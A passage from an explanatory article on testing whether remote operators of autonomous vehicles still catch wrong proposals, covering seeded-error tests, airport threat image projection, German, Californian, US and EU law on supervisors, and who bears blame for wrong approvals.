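Markey had asked the companies for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional reported none. May Mobility and Waymo treated the information as confidential. McNamara sent Waymo's refusal five weeks after the Austin incident and two weeks before the NTSB published its account.

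The Austin bus carried cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, and Koopman thinks such cameras are why most of the school bus reports come from that city. Without a camera or a crash, a wrong answer about a temporary sign or a police officer's gesture would probably leave only a log entry for a request that an agent resolved in a few seconds.

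## How to test whether confirmation is still a check

Most wrong approvals go unnoticed unless someone looks for them, because the robot proceeds without incident and the log shows that an operator resolved the request. To find out whether its operators still check proposals, a company has to search for wrong approvals or plant wrong proposals and see who approves them.

### Figures that look reassuring

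The approval rate can't answer the question, because a careful operator and a careless one may both approve 97% of proposals.

Average review time is only a slightly better measure. An average of 15 seconds could come from an operator who spends 15 seconds on every request, or from one who approves eight requests in ten after 4 seconds and spends about a minute on each of the other two. The second operator may be good at spotting which scenes need time, or may be approving the eight without looking. Review time also includes any time the operator spends reading a message on another screen.

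A clean accident record proves even less. Suppose an operator approves everything and 1% of proposals are wrong. The robot's on-board check stops nine in ten of the wrong ones, and one in 100 of the rest ends in a collision. That makes one collision per 100,000 requests, or one per 2,000 hours at 50 requests an hour. More than a third of such operators would get through a 2,000-hour working year without a collision, as would about 82% of operators who caught 80% of wrong proposals. A year without a collision is therefore only weak evidence that an operator is catching errors. A large company would see more collisions in total, but it would still have to trace them back to approvals.

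### Measures that can tell

The most direct test is to seed errors, inserting proposals the tester knows are wrong and counting how many the operator refuses. The tester must also measure how often the operator refuses good proposals, because an operator who refused everything would catch every seeded error. If real proposals are rarely wrong, the operator's refusal rate on them is a close estimate of this false-rejection rate. When 1% of real proposals are wrong, for example, the estimate is only slightly high.

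The catch rate on seeded errors should be interpreted alongside the refusal rate on ordinary requests. Suppose an operator refuses 3% of ordinary requests and catches 2 of 14 seeded errors. Someone who refused 3% of all requests at random would catch at least two about 6% of the time, so the result is compatible with rubber-stamping. Three catches would be much harder to explain by luck, since the chance of three or more is under 1%. A small test can therefore show that an operator is not a complete rubber stamp, but showing that the operator is good at catching errors takes more evidence.

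A company can also send a random sample of real requests to a second operator who sees the scene but not the robot's proposal. The second operator draws a path or answers an open question. A reviewer then studies every case where the two operators disagree, with plenty of time and the video of what happened next. If 1% of proposals are wrong, the company has to duplicate about 1,400 requests to find 14 wrong proposals. At 45 seconds each, that is 17.5 hours of extra work before the reviewer starts, and more if the second operator overlooks some errors.

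Many disagreements will be harmless, because there are often two sensible ways round a lorry. Both operators also see the same camera pictures, so neither will notice a worker whom every camera misses. But unlike seeded errors, the comparison measures how strongly a proposal influences the answer. If 95% of operators approve a path to the left of an obstacle when the robot proposes it, but only 60% choose the left when they see no proposal, the proposal is determining the choice in many cases, even if both sides are safe. Layton and colleagues found a gap of this kind among airline pilots.

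A company can make use of review times by comparing them with the minimum time needed to look at the evidence. In the invented example of a car that proposes to turn across a cycle lane, the evidence was five seconds of rear-camera video, so an operator who approved the turn after three seconds could not have watched all of it. If 30% of approvals for such turns arrive that early, operators gave at least 30% of them without seeing all the relevant evidence.

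A long review doesn't prove that the operator checked the proposed action, though. The convoy participants spent about as long on the detours they wrongly accepted as on those they rightly refused. Operators who learn of a five-second threshold can also wait it out. It is safer to use the measure to decide when to look more closely than to include it in anyone's score.

All of these measures are more informative when a company splits them by operator workload and by how many requests the operator has already handled. An 80% catch rate for the whole day could hide a drop from 90% in the first hour to 70% in the last. To compare two periods fairly, the tester has to place the seeded errors at random. Otherwise, fast and careless operators may receive more of the late errors, which is a possible flaw in Anthropic's study of planted commands.

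### How many errors a test needs

Suppose a company wants to be 95% sure that an operator catches more than 80% of wrong proposals. An operator whose true catch rate was exactly 80% would catch 14 out of 14 only 4.4% of the time (0.8^14), so 14 catches in a row are good evidence of a rate above 80%. Thirteen are not quite enough, because the same operator would catch 13 out of 13 5.5% of the time.

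Good operators can easily fail this test. The table shows versions that allow some misses, and how often an operator whose true catch rate is 90% would pass each one.

| Seeded errors shown | Misses allowed | Chance that a 90% operator passes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 23% |
| 22 | 1 | 34% |
| 30 | 2 | 41% |

Most operators of this standard would fail the 14-error test, so a failure does not prove carelessness. A test that passed four out of five of them and still failed weak operators just as reliably would need more than 80 seeded errors.

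Waiting for natural errors takes far longer. If an operator handles 50 requests an hour and 1% are wrong, 14 wrong proposals take about 28 hours of work to appear. At 0.1% they take about 280 hours, or seven 40-hour weeks. Someone would also have to recognise each one as wrong. Ten operators together would meet 14 errors in a tenth of the time, but the result would describe the team as a whole and, like the convoy average, could hide operators who caught nothing.

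Detecting a trend takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% early in a shift to 70% late in it, a tester would need about 62 seeded errors in each period. One operator who received one an hour would need 124 hours, or about three weeks of full-time work, to see them all. A team of ten would need about a day and a half, but the company would then learn only whether the team as a whole tires, not whether a particular person does.

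### Running a seeded-error programme

Testers first need to choose errors that the robot cannot correct after approval, such as a misread temporary sign or a school bus whose red lights the software has missed. A path that clips a parked car is a poor choice if the robot's own check would stop it. Testers can collect suitable errors from past wrong proposals, near misses and cases in which audits overturned an approval. They can also take a recorded scene and alter the proposal, for example by drawing the path on the wrong side of the cones.

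The evidence against the proposal has to be on the screen. If an operator approves a path towards a worker whom no camera shows, that isn't evidence of rubber-stamping. Such scenes can still show whether operators ask for a better view, but the tester should score them separately.

The test also has to keep the error from reaching a real vehicle. The safest method is a replay, in which the operator receives a recorded scene that looks like a live request and the test system records the answer without any connection to a vehicle. Giving the request the number of a vehicle that doesn't exist adds a second barrier, so that even if someone misconfigures the replay, a misrouted approval reaches no robot. Swapping a wrong proposal into the request of a real waiting car would look more convincing, but one fault in the interception could cause an accident.

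An operator who sees a replay of an injured cyclist may call an ambulance, so testers should use scenes that call for outside help only in training. Operators who normally watch the car drive off will also notice if a replay ends as soon as they click. The simplest solution is to tell them immediately that the request was a test and whether they got it right.

Staff should know from the start that seeded errors occur, but not when. If the tests were secret, operators would lose trust in the company once somebody recognised one, and would reasonably ask which other requests had been fake. Knowing about the tests may also improve checking, since students who expected to justify their decisions followed a computer's wrong advice less often. Operators must be told to treat every request as real, because one who dismisses a strange scene as "probably a test" could leave a real emergency waiting.

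How a company uses the test results affects how operators behave in the tests. If an operator loses a bonus for missing one seeded error, the safest response is to refuse anything unusual, and the false-rejection rate rises. Managers would do better to use individual results for coaching at first, and to act against an operator only based on a long record.

Seeding also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. Suppose 1% of real proposals are wrong and the tester adds enough seeded errors to raise the share to 3%. An operator with a d′ of 2 who tried only to maximise correct answers would then catch 23% of the wrong proposals instead of 10%. This benefit lasts only as long as the programme, so the catch rate from a seeded week is a poor guide to a week without seeds.

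The extra requests also take time. One seeded error for every 50 requests adds 2% to the work. In the earlier example of a room with ten operators at 90% load, that would lengthen the average wait from 20 seconds to about 26. A manager will want to switch the tests off during a surge, which is when the catch rate is most likely to fall. One compromise is to keep a few tests running until the queue reaches a preset limit, and to record when they stopped.

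The company can also send the seeded errors that operators approved to a simulated robot and see how many its on-board check refuses. If operators catch 70% of seeded errors and the check refuses 80% of the rest, 6% would have got past both. Measuring the two miss rates separately and multiplying them could give a much lower figure if operators and the check tend to miss the same errors.

### What airports learned from planted threats

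Airport security has used a similar method, called threat image projection, for years. The software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then gets a message that they caught or missed a test image, and the passenger's bag continues either way.

The method can show how performance changes during real work. *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (Meuter and Lacherez, 2016) analysed four months of results from airport screeners. Screeners caught fewer projected threats on longer shifts when many bags were passing through, and the decline appeared within the first ten minutes of the busy shifts. Remote operators may not show the same pattern, because bags differ from street scenes and a screener sees several a minute, but a fleet could find out with the same kind of data.

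One objection is that staff learn to recognise the fakes. A screener who has seen the same projected pistol five times may be recognising the picture rather than the danger, which would raise the catch rate without improving security. Staff can also spot a fake when the projected object sits where no real object could fit. Replays would have the same problem in a robot fleet, where an operator may notice, for example, that the trees have leaves in December.

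A company can test whether operators have learned to recognize seeded errors by comparing their catch rates on new and repeated ones. A much higher rate on the repeated errors means they have. Showing each error to an operator only once solves this, but a full-time operator would need about 1,800 errors a year at one an hour, or a little over 200 at one per shift. Operators also talk to each other, so a memorable error may be useless as a test after a week.

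The objection that real errors differ from planted ones is harder to answer, because testers plant the mistakes they have thought of. Becker and colleagues found that planted targets help people find rare ones mainly when the two look alike, so planting many misplaced cones may not help operators catch a mistake that happens once a year at a level crossing. The sample of real requests sent to a second operator is a partial safeguard. If operators catch 85% of planted errors but only half of the real errors in the sample, the planted errors are too easy.

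### What the law requires

The German Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909, as amended in May 2026), published by the federal justice ministry, provides for a technical supervisor, who must be a natural person and can switch off a vehicle's autonomous driving or approve a manoeuvre. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, section 1e requires it to stop in as safe a place as possible, propose manoeuvres and send the supervisor the data needed to decide.

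Section 1f requires the supervisor to evaluate the manoeuvre and release the vehicle for it as soon as the vehicle has displayed it, provided that the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety. On a plain reading, a supervisor who releases a safe manoeuvre without looking has still broken the duty to evaluate it. A supervisor who cannot see behind the van has no duty to release the car. But "as soon as" also requires the supervisor to act promptly, which leaves room for an employer to press for speed.

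The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor sets and refuse it if it would endanger people. This check covers danger but not legality, so a wrong answer about a traffic rule could pass it on an empty road.

Section 1g requires the vehicle's keeper, usually the fleet company, to store the number and times of releases and other data, including commands the vehicle receives from outside, network delay and weather. It doesn't list refusals, although they may appear among the commands, or whether a released manoeuvre was right. Regulators can therefore count approvals from these records but can't calculate a catch rate. An investigator could get partial evidence by looking for releases shortly before accidents and near-accidents, which the keeper must also store data on. The federal motor transport authority may give universities non-personal data for accident research, so an independent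 study is at least possible.

The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the ordinance on approving and operating autonomous vehicles, requires supervisors to have an engineering degree or a technician's qualification in a relevant field, training from the manufacturer and a valid driving licence. Supervisors may use helpers with at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade, and helpers who release manoeuvres also need a driving licence. The manufacturer must retrain helpers at least once a year, in a course that ends with a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions.

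An examiner could include wrong proposals among those malfunctions, which would make the yearly test a small seeded-error exercise. The ordinance does not require this, and people who know they are being tested will check more carefully than usual. Its provisions on supervisors do not require anyone to measure the catch rate in daily work.

The ordinance also requires the supervisor to investigate why a vehicle entered its safe stopped state, and whether it needed to, before letting it leave. The supervisor must record the result. If authorities apply this requirement to every request for a manoeuvre, it will be hard to reconcile with answers given within a few seconds.

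California's rules deal mainly with emergencies. According to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), companies have had to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds since 1 July 2026, about six months after the San Francisco blackout. They must also direct their vehicles out of an area within two minutes of an official message. Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, adds duties, most from July 2028. Remote drivers will have to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. That rule may not cover the operators who confirm proposals, because a person who only approves a path does not drive the car.

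The new law also requires enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. That would help during a blackout if network capacity were the limit, but a car would still have to wait if no operator were free. Companies will have to give the state quarterly records on crashes, stranded vehicles and their response to system failures. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version described monthly reporting that also covered remote assistants. The Legal 500's list of duties under the final law does not include measuring whether operators catch wrong proposals.

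In Washington, the main steps since the Senate report are still proposals. Senator Markey's office (2026) promised a bill that would set reporting requirements and standards for where remote operators work, how they qualify and how long the connection may lag. These things matter, but an operator could meet all of the standards and still approve every action the robot proposes. The bill's reporting requirements are undecided. An earlier bill, which his office announced in January 2026, would make companies report miles travelled, unplanned stops and injuries. Those figures would help to show how often vehicles get stuck, but not how often operators approve bad ways of getting them moving.

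Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that the road-safety regulator NHTSA has begun updating its guidance on automated vehicles for the first time since 2017 and has opened a docket for public comments that covers remote assistance. A duty to measure could also come from a requirement for a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough. In May 2026 a House committee voted 62 to 2 to approve a bill that would require one for driverless trucks, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). If a truck maker's safety case relied on remote staff to stop bad manoeuvres, a regulator could reasonably ask how many they stop. The outline of the bill does not mention a catch rate.

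The European Union's AI Act (2024) comes closest to naming the problem. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. A warning in a manual and an hour of training might satisfy much of this requirement. Awareness is also a weak remedy, as the failed warnings about rare road hazards showed. Article 14 does not require providers to measure how often overseers catch mistakes.

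Article 14 also largely leaves out robot fleets on the road, because the Act, as adopted in 2024, does not apply it directly to products under EU vehicle-approval law. Instead, the European Commission has to take the requirement into account when it writes new rules under that law. Drones that fall under EU aviation law are in a similar position. The 2024 text treats machinery differently, so Article 14 could apply directly to a pavement delivery robot if its AI has a safety function and the product needs an outside body's assessment. Different requirements may therefore apply to two robots with the same approval screen because one drives on the road and the other on the pavement.

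### Who answers for a wrong approval

Suppose a supervisor in Germany has eight seconds to judge a scene that takes twenty to understand, lets the car proceed, and the car hits a worker. The supervisor had a duty to evaluate the manoeuvre, but the car's keeper has to ensure that supervisors can carry out their tasks and has to provide suitable rooms and computer systems. A court could find either or both at fault.

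Authorities may collect supervisors' names and release times, but the list in section 1g does not include queue length or the number of vehicles a supervisor was handling. An investigator could reconstruct some of that from release times across the whole fleet, though it is much easier to establish which supervisor approved a release than how busy that supervisor was.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. She drew on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, where much of the public blame fell on operators and pilots who were struggling with confusing automation.

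In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety operator in the driving seat was looking at a phone. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their tendency to relax around automation. A remote operator with a queue of requests from forty cars has less control than a safety operator who can reach the brake pedal.

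One reply to Elish is that operators who bear no responsibility have less reason to check what they approve. The accountability experiment with students partly supports this. The operator also played a part in what happened, since the robot would not have moved without the approval. Excusing every hurried approval would remove the reason for having a person confirm the robot's actions.

Elish's argument is strongest where operators could not have done better, which a company can test by replaying the scene to ten colleagues of similar experience, with the same camera views and a similar queue. If seven also approve, the conditions explain most of the failure, and disciplining one person will not prevent the next. If nine refuse, there is a better case against the individual. Accident investigators call this a substitution test. It works only if the colleagues do not know that the case ended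 badly, and even then they may look harder because they know it is a test.

The law could also change who has the duty to evaluate a manoeuvre. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, recommends allowing companies, not only natural persons, to be the technical supervisor, with clearly assigned roles inside the organisation. Bitkom's reasons are practicality and larger fleets, not fairness to staff. The change might still shield operators, because the duty would rest with the organisation that decides on staffing, but it could equally leave nobody with a personal duty to look. Either way, investigators would need to know more than who approved the manoeuvre, so each approval should be stored with the queue length, the time since the operator's last break and the camera views they opened.
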